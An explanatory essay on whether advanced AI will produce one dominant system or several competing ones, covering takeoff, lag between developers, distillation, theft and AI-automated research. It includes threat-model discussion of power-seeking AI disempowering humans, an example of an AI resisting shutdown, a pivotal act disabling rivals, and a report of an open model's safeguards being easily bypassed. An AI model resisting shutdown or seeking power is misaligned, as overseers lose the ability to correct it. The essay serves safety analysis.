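# A world of several competing advanced AIs: how likely it is, and whether safety work should give it priority

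## One dominant AI or several: the terms and the two questions

Companies and governments in several countries are trying to build artificial intelligence (AI) that equals or exceeds human ability at most intellectual work. Researchers who study the dangers of such systems disagree about who will hold power once someone succeeds. One AI, or the group that owns it, might get so far ahead that nobody could resist it. Or there might be several AIs of similar strength, with different owners and aims, none able to command the rest. Researchers usually call the first a unipolar outcome and the second a multipolar outcome.

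Whether people expect one dominant AI or several affects what they think is worth doing now. In a unipolar world, the outcome depends almost entirely on what the dominant AI pursues and who, if anyone, directs it. In a multipolar world, a careful developer cannot make the future safe alone, because a careless rival may own an equally strong system. Bargains, threats and wars between AIs add further danger.

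### The terms

A *unipolar outcome* is a situation in which one AI, or one actor with AI, controls all potential rivals. For example, a company's AI might be able to switch off any competing system on Earth. A *multipolar outcome* is a lasting situation in which several AIs, or several actors with AIs, have comparable power and none controls the rest. For example, the United States, China and two large companies might each run a powerful AI for decades, with each able to deter the others. If four projects have comparable power for a month and then one defeats the other three, the outcome is unipolar. In the student dissertation *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, Wu (2022) requires only that the situation be stable for a significant time, not forever.

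*Singleton* is an older and wider term. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defined it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, one that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the main features of its domain, such as taxation and territory. Examples include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, and a superintelligent machine (one far more capable than any human) that nobody could thwart. All of them could solve global coordination problems, such as arms races, that independent powers may be unable to solve. Bostrom allows a singleton to contain an enormous variety of agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does, so a world can have both many AIs and a singleton. For example, if the owners of ten powerful AIs signed a treaty and could enforce it on each other and on everyone else, the treaty organisation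 would be the singleton.

A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead in technology and other resources large enough to permit complete world domination. Takahashi (2018), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, gives a more precise test, which is that the leader must have an effective countermeasure to every possible move by its opponents. This test is hard to meet. The United States had atomic bombs before the Soviet Union did, but, as Wu points out, its lead was too small to make it dominant. The holder of a decisive strategic advantage might also choose not to use it. One way to use it is a *pivotal act*, a deliberate step by the first developer of a powerful AI that stops anyone else from building a dangerous one, such as disabling the specialised chips in every other laboratory. Whether a developer should or would do this is a separate dispute.

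*Lag* is the time between when the leader reaches a capability and when a follower does. If one laboratory's AI first runs a chemistry experiment unaided in January and a rival's does so in July, the lag is six months. *Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. How much a lag matters depends on how long takeoff lasts. A six-month lag hardly matters if takeoff lasts twenty years, but if it lasts three months, the leader finishes before the follower begins.

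*Recursive self-improvement* is AI doing the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. For example, an AI might find a cheaper way to train models, and its developer might use that method to train a successor that finds an even cheaper one. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021) uses the phrase only for a particular system that improves itself, and warns that such loops can peter out as well as explode. Carlsmith also separates several properties that people conflate under "takeoff". A takeoff can be fast, discontinuous (much faster than past trends would suggest), or concentrated (leaving one actor with much more powerful AI than anyone else). These properties need not occur together. A very fast takeoff could still leave a dozen developers level with one another if all of them speed up together.

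*Alignment* is the match between what an AI pursues and what its developers, users or humanity want. An AI that is asked by its owner to cure a disease, and resists every attempt to switch it off because a pause would delay the cure, is badly aligned. Developers, users and humanity can want different things. An AI might match its owner's wishes perfectly while the owner is planning a war, so a world of several AIs, each aligned with its owner, would not necessarily be peaceful.

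### From the 2008 debate to *Superintelligence*

The argument took much of its present form in late 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on a blog whether an AI could improve itself very quickly. The exchange later became a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" was their word for a sudden burst of improvement.

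Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool. Some tools help people improve other tools, and sometimes a set of tools can be used to improve one another. UberTool plans to keep improving such a set in private, reserving the main gains for its own toolmakers, until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. By Hanson's count, no more than three bursts of mutual improvement in all of human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

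The closest real case was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 he proposed using computers to build tools that would help in building better tools, and in 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing, email and hypertext. Despite this head start on a powerful self-improving technology, the team did not outpace everyone else, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson argued that an effective tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones accumulate in a large community of builders and users. This gives reason to doubt that a small team with an AI would fare differently.

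Yudkowsky's answer was recursivity, his term for how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. He thought that this, together with early wins helping to produce later ones, explained why human brains took over the planet and Engelbart did not. Hanson was not sure he understood the idea, and did not see why AIs should gain more from earlier wins than human toolmakers do. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, quotes Hanson's later description of the scenario he doubts, a "local" explosion in which a single AI system and a small supporting team start with resources that are tiny on a global scale, then find one big innovation in the AI's software architecture.

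Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed more on some of the underlying factors than their conclusions suggest. Hanson listed conditions that make the best competitor much better than the rest, such as a design whose quality depends on a few crucial choices. He also listed conditions that keep competitors close to each other, such as leaks of information, shared standards and firms that need each other's products. Yudkowsky accepted every item and added more. Looking at history, Hanson argued that our form of life had wiped out all trace of any other on Earth, while farming and industry had led to far less lopsided outcomes, mainly because information had become leakier. Much of the later argument is about which of these precedents AI will resemble.

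Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) set out the debate as a chain of conditions. Katja Grace summarised the relevant chapter for an online reading group in *Superintelligence 7* (2014). A project gains a decisive strategic advantage if it is far enough ahead of the others. A faster takeoff widens the gap, which also depends on other factors, such as the diffusion of ideas. Bostrom noted that leading projects in some past technological races were a few months to a few years ahead. Such a lead might be enough, because if progress accelerates during takeoff, a project that starts just behind the leader could still be far inferior when the leader reaches superintelligence. Bostrom also expected that an AI which gained a decisive strategic advantage would form a singleton more readily than people in the same position.

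Grace printed a dissent by the AI researcher Paul Christiano beside the summary. Christiano argued that new technologies normally spread, because a small group with an advantage still does research more slowly than the rest of the world put together, and usually gains more by selling or leasing what it has. To outcompete the world, a team with a budget of $1 billion would need something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity, which would let it do the work of $10 trillion. In the discussion below the post, Christiano called that a modest fraction of total output. A reader there objected that a would-be ruler need not outproduce the whole economy if it can overpower the right part of it, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere. Christiano agreed with Bostrom that a very fast and surprising change in capability could produce a decisive advantage, but thought such a change unlikely. Grace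 likewise wrote that few people expected one project to dictate the future, often because they did not believe a project could overtake the world in less than a month.

### How the same words come to mean different things

Some disagreements about polarity are real, like the one over the speed of takeoff, but others arise because people are counting different things. If one company runs a million copies of a single model for its own purposes, there are a million AIs but one actor. If the company instead sells the model to a hundred governments, a hundred actors are using one model. As Grace pointed out, the instances of an AI could together be far more capable than the rest of humanity without the AI having a decisive strategic advantage, because different parties control the instances and they do not form one strategic unit. Control of new technologies usually ends up divided in this way.

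One can also count sets of goals. Wu does so, and speaks of competition between several AIs only where their goals differ and none can destroy or control the others. Bostrom goes further and allows that if all sufficiently advanced individuals or cultures came to accept the same values, they would together form a singleton, even without a ruler. By contrast, the short definition by Raemon and Dakara in *Multipolar Scenarios* requires only that no single AI or agent take over the world. If five companies each had an AI and all five AIs had the same aims, a person who counts companies would call that world multipolar and a person who counts goals would not, even if they agreed on every fact about it. How far copies and like-minded systems would act as one is an empirical question that can't be settled by choosing a label.

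A forecast of either outcome also needs a date, or at least a stage, because a world with several competing AIs could later become a singleton. Bostrom's 2005 "singleton hypothesis" is that intelligent life from Earth will *eventually* form a singleton, and he thought it more likely true than not. He cited the long climb from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms and city-states to nation states and international bodies, along with technologies such as better surveillance that could make central control easier, though he listed cryptography as a force in the other direction. Someone could accept all of this and still expect several rivals to remain for a century after powerful AI arrives. The *Superintelligence* reading group scheduled multipolar scenarios and the formation of a singleton after the transition for separate weeks. Takahashi likewise allows for a singleton to arise later within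 the multipolar scenario, and uses a separate name, the ecosystem scenario, for a world in which limits on AI performance rule one out.

The terms also do not specify whether humans are still in charge. A world with five AIs is multipolar whether each obeys a government or none obeys anyone. Carlsmith's fear is that practically all humans could permanently lose power, whether to one system or to many. He observes that no single human or human institution rules the world, yet chimpanzees are still at our mercy. The level of risk therefore cannot be determined from polarity alone. If nearly all the most capable systems seek power in ways nobody intended and drive most scientific and economic growth, Carlsmith considers the human position tenuous however fast the takeoff was and however many systems there are. His estimate of the probability of catastrophe from such systems by 2070, about 5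 per cent in 2021 and above 10 per cent a year later, did not assume that one of them would win.

In December 2026 several developers share the frontier, among them the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Chinese developers make the best *open-weight models*, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. These are some months behind the best public systems. The leading laboratories also have stronger models that they have not released, so outsiders cannot tell from public products alone how far ahead the leader is. No developer controls its rivals. If we count owners, this world is multipolar, and humans are in charge of it. It has not yet gone through a takeoff, and people disagree about whether the arrangement would survive one.

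### Likelihood and priority

How likely a multipolar outcome is and how much safety work should aim at it are different questions, because an unlikely outcome can deserve more work than a likely one if it would do much more harm. A coastal town, for example, can be right to spend more on a sea wall than on umbrellas, even though rain next year is nearly certain and a great flood is very unlikely.

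Suppose, using invented numbers, that a multipolar outcome has a 90 per cent chance and a unipolar one 10 per cent, and that a small research team must choose which to prepare for. Governments and companies already work hard on the multipolar case, so the team would lower the chance of catastrophe there by only 0.01 percentage points. Hardly anyone works on the unipolar case, so the team could lower the chance there by a full point. Multiplying each figure by the likelihood of its world gives a cut in overall risk of 0.009 points for the multipolar work and 0.1 for the unipolar work, about eleven times as much, so the team should spend little of its time on the likelier outcome. If the numbers were swapped, so that the multipolar outcome had a 10 per cent chance and hardly anyone was preparing for it, the same arithmetic would favour the multipolar work. Differences in how much good the work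 can do may easily outweigh differences in likelihood.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggested that activists who want the greatest expected impact might plan for scenarios in which larger players are not paying attention, since a small group has more leverage there. Grace replied that activists can also try to change whether the larger players pay attention. Her reply applies to polarity too, because people can try to influence whether one AI dominates or several compete, as well as prepare for the outcome. Work that makes a multipolar world safer becomes more valuable as that world becomes more likely. Work to prevent such a world is valuable only if the alternative is better and someone can change the odds. If a multipolar world is almost certain whatever anyone does, preparing for it could still be worthwhile even though trying to prevent it would do little good.

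## How quickly an AI advance reaches other developers

If rivals can reproduce each of a leading developer's advances within a few months, the likely result is a world of several comparable AIs, unless takeoff is very fast. A developer that could keep its advances to itself for years might pull ahead of everyone even in a slow takeoff.

Researchers have measured the lag mainly for open-weight models, because anyone can test them. The leading American models are mostly closed, meaning the developer keeps the parameters on its own servers and sells access. The lag between developers of these closed models matters more to whether one developer comes to dominate, but there is much less data on it.

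### How followers catch up

A follower can make the same discovery independently. According to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), a newsletter from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, this is the only route that gives a developer with little computing power a chance of overtaking the leaders, because the others mainly help it catch up. Scarcity can make such a developer inventive. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, devised new methods for designing and training its models. But discovery takes experiments, and AI laboratories already spend most of their computing budgets on those. The richest laboratories also pay more, with a junior researcher earning about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Companies with plenty of chips have made many of the most notable advances, including reasoning models, which work through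 a problem at length before answering.

Published results and hints save a follower some of this work. When OpenAI announced o1, the first reasoning model, in September 2024, it showed a graph of performance rising with the amount of computation the model used on an answer. Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) that this announcement alone made similar systems much easier to build. Several other laboratories had reasoning models within months, and some used several times less computing power to train them. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release.

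From a hint, a follower learns that something works and roughly where to look. The follower still has to find the details and then train a model, which might take another three months, and the leader makes further progress in the meantime. Leaders can also give fewer hints. Speakers on ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about technology and China, were already describing AI research as "closed-door" not long after GPT-4 came out in 2023.

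Staff know things that no company publishes, such as which promising ideas failed. Some take this knowledge to a new employer, and others share it in conversation. Lambert (2026) writes in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* that it is accepted in Silicon Valley that people chat with friends after work about the latest technical secrets of their models. Chinese developers share knowledge more deliberately, by building on each other's published work. Staff moves help leading developers as well as those behind them. Researchers have left OpenAI for the smaller French company Mistral AI, but others move from poorer institutions to richer ones, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

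*Distillation* is now used loosely to mean training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. It transfers the stronger model's abilities but not the methods that produced them. DeepSeek used its R1 model to train several smaller ones this way. On problems from a mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8 per cent, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 per cent, and one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9 per cent, so distillation works less well for smaller models. It needs surprisingly little data. About 4 billion tokens (fragments of text) were enough to distil R1. Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of training on the outputs of its model Claude, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens. Epoch AI considers distillation the most convincing explanation of how developers with few chips keep up, and guesses that it makes their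 computing power go several times further, though probably not ten times.

A leading developer can block distillation by keeping its strongest model to itself or selling it only to selected customers. Distillation may also be becoming less effective, because developers increasingly train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success, and a follower must build that practice environment for itself. A White House memorandum of April 2026 asserted that distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this was no longer consistently true, citing the cybersecurity skills of the Chinese model GLM 5.1 as a counterexample.

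Someone who stole a model's weights would get the whole model at once, but would still need enough chips to run it and would not necessarily know how to build its successor. Davidson considers both spies and hackers hard to stop. If a thief used a stolen model in secret, public measurements of the lag would not reflect the theft.

Open release spreads an advance as theft does, but to everyone and with the developer's consent. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, explains that the developer can no longer monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model, and that users can remove its safeguards. Users soon need no special equipment to run a model of similar ability, since Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier of a year earlier or less.

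This route depends on developers remaining willing to release their models openly, and they change their minds. Meta's chief executive wrote in July 2024 that open source was the path forward, but the company later backed away from it. Baidu moved toward open source after DeepSeek published R1. Developers can also delay a release without abandoning openness. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the Chinese developer Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks in August 2026 to test and strengthen its safety controls.

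A follower's access to chips limits how quickly it can use what it learns. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. American export controls keep the best chips from Chinese companies, which can partly get around the controls by smuggling chips or renting computing power abroad. The shortage affects sales as well as research. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling its model Kimi K3 in July 2026 because it had run out of capacity. Publishing the model's weights lets other companies run it on their own machines.

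### How far behind open-weight models are

All the measurements compare release dates. Researchers take an open model, find when the best closed model was about as good, and count the months between the two releases. The results range from about two months to ten, partly because "about as good" can mean several things.

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open models had lagged behind the best closed models by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. Its headline rounded the average to three months. Epoch compared models on its Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks (standard tests), and counted an open model as having caught up if the difference in scores was not statistically significant. DeepSeek-V2, for instance, counted as matching GPT-4 after about 14 months, although it scored 125 and GPT-4 scored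 126. At times the gap closed entirely, as when Meta's open Llama 3.1 was level with the best closed model for a while in the summer of 2024.

Epoch AI repeated the exercise in May 2026 and found an average lag of four months. This time, for each day from 1 January to 28 May, it identified the best open model available and looked for the latest date on which the closed frontier was not significantly better. When it required the open model to have a strictly higher score, the estimate rose to six months. Changing the test therefore made more difference than the apparent growth from three months to four. Four months is also well inside the earlier confidence interval, so the two results are only weak evidence that the lag is growing.

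A 2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks set score thresholds on each benchmark, usually 5 percentage points apart, and measured the time between the first closed model crossing a threshold and the first open model doing so. Across about 110 such intervals, open models lagged by four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions are not freely available. Both lags were smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and have grown since.

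The most likely reason for the difference is that developers of open models tune them to public tests or fail to remove the test questions from their training data. Epoch AI suspects the same, and warns that its own averages may understate the gap. Other errors push the private figure up. Testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and faulty hosting can lower the scores. OpenAI also had access to part of one of the private benchmarks, which may have helped its models. Still, the private tests are a better guide to how an open model will do on unfamiliar work.

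*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the shortest recent figure, using another composite score, the Artificial Analysis Progress Index. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, the model was level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days earlier. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open model had appeared in the meantime. Moonshot had been selling access to Kimi since 23 October, as *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) noted that day, and counting to that date reduces the initial lag from 64 days to 52. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind on 3 December, so the overall figure depends heavily on one Chinese company.

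The lag also varies by skill. In cybersecurity, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, the best open model, matched the scores the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI found a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

In July, AISI reported a lag of four to seven months for cybersecurity, down from six to ten in most of 2025. It gave GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, 70 short hacking tasks with five attempts at each, and the model did about as well as closed models from February. AISI then tested it on simulated company networks, one of which requires 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. There it got only as far as a closed model from November 2025. The lag was therefore larger on long tasks than on short ones, though AISI had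 fewer long tasks and regards that comparison as weaker evidence. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found GLM-5.2 level with a February model on cybersecurity, but level with a December 2025 model across all subjects.

A single ability can spread faster than average. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own, and gave access only to trusted defenders. About five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 had similar strong abilities. Its weights were public by then, and simple techniques got past its safeguards in at least 64 per cent of attempts.

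The measured lag depends partly on when it is measured. SemiAnalysis, a newsletter on the chip and AI industries, describes a cycle in which one laboratory jumps ahead, rivals work out how, and the gap closes until the next jump. DeepSeek V3 roughly matched GPT-4o in December 2024, seven months after GPT-4o came out, but by then OpenAI had released a preview of o1. The lag will look long just after a jump and short just after a strong open release. Lambert judged in February 2026 that the gap was holding at about six months, and was surprised that open models stayed so close to companies with vastly more resources.

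### The gap between the closed developers

Epoch AI's scores also allow a rough estimate of the lag between closed developers. The table lists their main releases over five months, using each model's best-scoring version.

| Release date | Model | Developer | Score on Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google DeepMind | 153.5 |
| 24 November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 149.9 |
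| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 154.2 |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 155.9 |
| 5 February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 155.3 |
| 19 February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google DeepMind | 156.6 |
| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 157.7 |
| 8 April 2026 | Muse Spark | Meta | 155.1 |
| 16 April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 156.2 |
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 159.4 |

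Google DeepMind led with Gemini 3 Pro in November. OpenAI passed its score after 23 days and Anthropic after 79. Google DeepMind retook the lead on 19 February, and OpenAI overtook it in two weeks. Meta, which had fallen behind, came within a fraction of a point of Anthropic's February model in about two months. The lag between these companies was a few weeks to three months. The true differences may be even smaller, because the uncertainty range around each of the 2026 scores is more than ten points wide.

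The leaders were still close together in October 2026. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 58, Kimi K3.1 Pro 55, and Claude Fable 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon 53 each. If Kimi's score is right, this almost-open model was ahead of three closed flagships, but open models tend to do better on public tests than on private ones.

Rivals have also obtained striking results at almost the same time. In April 2026 AISI recorded some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had ever seen, in both Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture open since the late 1970s that is an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. In early December both companies announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the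 cryptography that protects the internet.

The cryptographic discoveries are especially informative because they involve models that outsiders cannot test. If one company's private models were far ahead of the other's, it would be odd for both to find such weaknesses at about the same stage. But announcement dates don't show when each company made its discovery, and the companies chose the date of the cryptography announcement together. A company with a finished proof also has a strong reason to publish it once a rival publishes, so two proofs released on the same day show only that the slower company had finished by then. There is also a selection effect, because people remember ties and pay less attention to results that only one company obtained.

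### What the figures leave out

Release dates do not show how long a developer had a model before anyone else could use it. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. DeepSeek-V2 was about 14 months behind GPT-4 by release date. Counting from the end of GPT-4's training makes the lag about 21 months, minus however long DeepSeek held back its own model. Raschka and Epoch AI both warn that closed developers may have stronger models they have not released. If leaders hold models back for longer than followers do, the true lag is longer than the one measured from release dates, and it could grow while the measured lag stays the same.

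Yudkowsky estimates the lag at three months to two years, and the public figures mostly fall near the lower end of that range. Adding half a year of secrecy would move them towards the middle. The figures don't measure how large a gap in capability a given lag produces.

Tighter chip rules have also had little time to affect the measurements. A further American restriction, on Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in data centres abroad, took effect only on 19 November 2026. That month the *Business Times*, citing unnamed sources, reported that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely.

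A longer interval between a follower's releases raises its average lag, even if each new model is as close to the leaders on release day as before. As an invented example, suppose a follower is two months behind on the day it releases a model, and the leaders advance steadily. If it releases a model every six months, its lag grows from two months to eight before the next release, and averages five. If it releases one every year, its lag grows to fourteen months and averages eight. A company short of chips would probably also be further behind on release day, which would raise both its maximum and average lag.

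### Whether leaks would fade once AIs do the research

If AIs did nearly all of a laboratory's research, they would not leave for higher salaries or talk about their work with friends, and the company could limit knowledge of its methods to a few human managers. It could also stop publishing and stop selling its best model, which would end distillation. Followers would then lose most of their sources of help just as AI research was speeding up, so they would fall further behind when a lead was most valuable.

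Parts of this are already plausible. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview shows that a company will sometimes keep its strongest model from ordinary customers. According to Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), closed developers may be able to train their models directly on feedback from their own users, which followers would find hard to copy. The gap in capability could also widen whether or not anything leaked. Epoch AI argues that companies with the most chips can run more of the best AIs on their own research, which could have this effect even if the gap in chips stayed the same.

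How much followers would lose if human leaks ended depends on how much they now learn from them. Chinese developers may learn fairly little this way. Epoch AI doubts that ideas copied from all sources combined come close to making up for a tenfold disadvantage in computing power. It points out that MiniMax and Zhipu AI still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, which they would be unlikely to do if they could learn the answers from the leaders' employees. The big American developers may have more to lose, because their staff mix socially and they recruit from one another. If so, the end of human leaks would most widen the gaps between the companies that are now closest together.

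Advances could still spread in other ways. Two laboratories with equally good AI researchers can make the same discovery independently. Theft might even become more rewarding than it is today. A thief who copies a model's weights now gets a product, but one who copied an automated researcher would also get a research staff, and perhaps much of what it knew about building its successor. A company that withholds its best model also gives up revenue that it could spend on chips, while a rival that keeps selling does not.

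The record so far doesn't settle whether the lag will grow. On broad composite scores it has stayed at about three or four months. AISI saw it shrink in cybersecurity between 2025 and mid-2026, while the comparison of 17 benchmarks shows it growing. But every leading laboratory still employs many human researchers, so the change that is supposed to stop the leaks has barely begun. The argument gives good reason to expect the lag to lengthen somewhat, particularly between the leading companies, but no good way to estimate by how much.

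### Diffusion through trade

In the Forethought essay, Davidson considers whether the country that leads in AI could outgrow the rest of the world until it produced more than 99 per cent of global output. Davidson finds diffusion the most convincing of several objections. Countries behind the frontier can copy discoveries that the leader has to make for itself, and they can do so without gossip or poaching. This is how Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for parts of the twentieth century.

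Suppose the United States is first to build AI that can do any intellectual work. It would then have abundant intellectual labor, which is most valuable when combined with workers, factories and raw materials, and most of those are in other countries. American companies would therefore sell their AIs' services abroad. An AI might direct workers in Germany to build advanced robots with their existing machines. Those robots would then build the next generation in Germany, and so on. If one American company had a monopoly, it could take most of the profit, but if several competed, much of it would go to the German firms. Anyone who bought a robot or a chip could also take it apart to see how it worked.

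The American government could forbid such sales, but the companies would lose a lot of revenue and might lose their customers to Chinese rivals. Davidson thinks that stopping advances from spreading would take a large, well-coordinated effort, and that the United States is not currently coordinated enough to make it. That could change if a small group seized power and used obedient AIs to control the government and the economy. It could also change if the United States and its allies, which together already produce more than half of world output, extended their export controls on chips and denied advanced AI to authoritarian countries. Advances would then spread only within that bloc.

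This argument is more relevant to wealth than to the lag between AI developers. The German manufacturer has robots and factories, but the AI that directs them still belongs to an American company, which could switch it off or, as Davidson suggests, instruct it not to help anyone copy the technology. American companies might also buy up the factories over time. Trade would help a follower build an equally capable AI only if it supplied what such an AI requires, above all advanced chips and outputs to train on. Factories also spread slowly compared with the lags measured in AI, which are months long. If takeoff lasted years, trade could give many countries enough industry to develop their own AIs or bargain with those who have them, but few of the German robots would be built in time if it lasted only a few months. Davidson is tentative about these conclusions, and is least certain about how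 fast technology would spread after such an AI arrived and how hard any government would try to stop that spread.

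## Whether a small lead grows or shrinks

A four-month lag can matter very little or a great deal, depending on how much AI improves in that time. So we cannot judge from the lag alone whether one developer will dominate. We also need to know how fast capability grows and whether the lag stays the same as growth speeds up.

### What a lag of four months is worth

Suppose two developers follow the same path, one of them some months behind, and capability doubles at regular intervals. The leader is then ahead by a factor of 2^(lag ÷ doubling time). With a four-month lag, that factor is about 1.3 if capability doubles every twelve months, 2 if it doubles every four months, 16 if it doubles every month, and more than 100,000 if it doubles every week. A lag of a few months becomes an enormous advantage only if capability doubles in much less time than the lag.

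The formula simplifies by treating capability as a single number. Capability could be measured by how many copies of the follower's AI would match the research output of one copy of the leader's. But an AI that is sixteen times as productive in research may not be sixteen times as good at hacking or persuasion.

If the follower's lag and the doubling time of AI capability both stay fixed, the ratio between the leader's capability and the follower's stays fixed too. If AIs take over research and the doubling time falls from twelve months to one, a leader who stays four months ahead goes from 1.3 times as capable as the follower to sixteen times. The ratio shrinks again when progress slows. If there is a ceiling on what AI can do, the follower reaches it four months after the leader. A burst of progress therefore gives the leader a temporary advantage, unless the leader uses the time to hold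 the follower back or to take something that the follower cannot get later.

### What keeps the doubling time long

In some early scenarios of recursive self-improvement, capability doubled in hours or even seconds. These scenarios assumed that an AI would think roughly as fast as a processor performs operations, at billions per second. Today's language models produce at most a few thousand tokens a second.

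Training a successor is slower still, typically taking three to six months. A leader four months ahead might therefore be only one generation ahead, and a sixteenfold advantage would have to come from that single generation. Chips, power stations and data centres also take months or years to build, however capable the leader's AI is. But training time is not a strict limit, because developers can improve the software around a model, such as its tools and instructions, without retraining it. Future AIs may also learn continuously from experience, as people do.

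Returns to research may also diminish. Developers have to double the resources they put into training for each further equal reduction in a model's errors. Algorithms have improved by a fairly steady percentage each year while the staff and money devoted to them have grown quickly, which suggests that each improvement takes more effort than the last. Even with no humans involved, if ideas get harder to find faster than AIs get better at finding them, each doubling of capability will take longer than the one before and self-improvement will slow down.

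### How fast AIs are taking over AI research

By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, according to the company's *When AI builds itself* (2026). A typical engineer there was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity, not quality. The company polled 130 research staff in March, and their median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic suspects this estimate is also somewhat high.

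Progress is quickest on tasks with a fixed goal. Anthropic gives each new Claude model some code that trains a small AI, and asks it to make the code run faster. The average speedup rose from threefold with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to 52-fold with Mythos Preview in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. In a more open-ended project, Claude agents studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed 23 per cent of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

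Researchers use the word *taste* for the skill of choosing problems and experiments and judging what the results mean. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures part of this skill separately from programming. The AI being tested proposes experiments and interprets the results, while the same second AI always writes and runs the code. Each of the eight tasks allows 40 hours of work on one advanced chip. Jaffe and Sherburn had 24 human experts do the tasks under the same conditions, at least two per task, and used the best attempt as the standard. An AI that reaches that attempt's score in half the chip time has a "compute multiplier" of 2.

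Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. The best models' multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since. When Jaffe and Sherburn put this trend into an existing forecasting model, the estimated probability that improving taste alone would set off runaway progress rose from 51 to 88 per cent. They call the exercise a naive extrapolation.

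Jaffe and Sherburn also compared final scores, ignoring how much chip time each AI had used, and found a doubling time of 14.6 months and no acceleration, so three months is not the doubling time of AI capability in general. The two results are compatible because scores usually rise slowly late in a project, which means a slightly better researcher can reach the expert's final score much sooner without ending up far ahead. The tasks also have quick, clear measures of success, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four tasks, the multipliers of two models fell by about half, although with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant.

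Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for new ideas in 540 final submissions from AIs and found none with a component new to the literature. Most tuned or combined known methods. The human experts did not invent anything in their 40 hours either, so the result is only weak evidence that people are more original than AIs.

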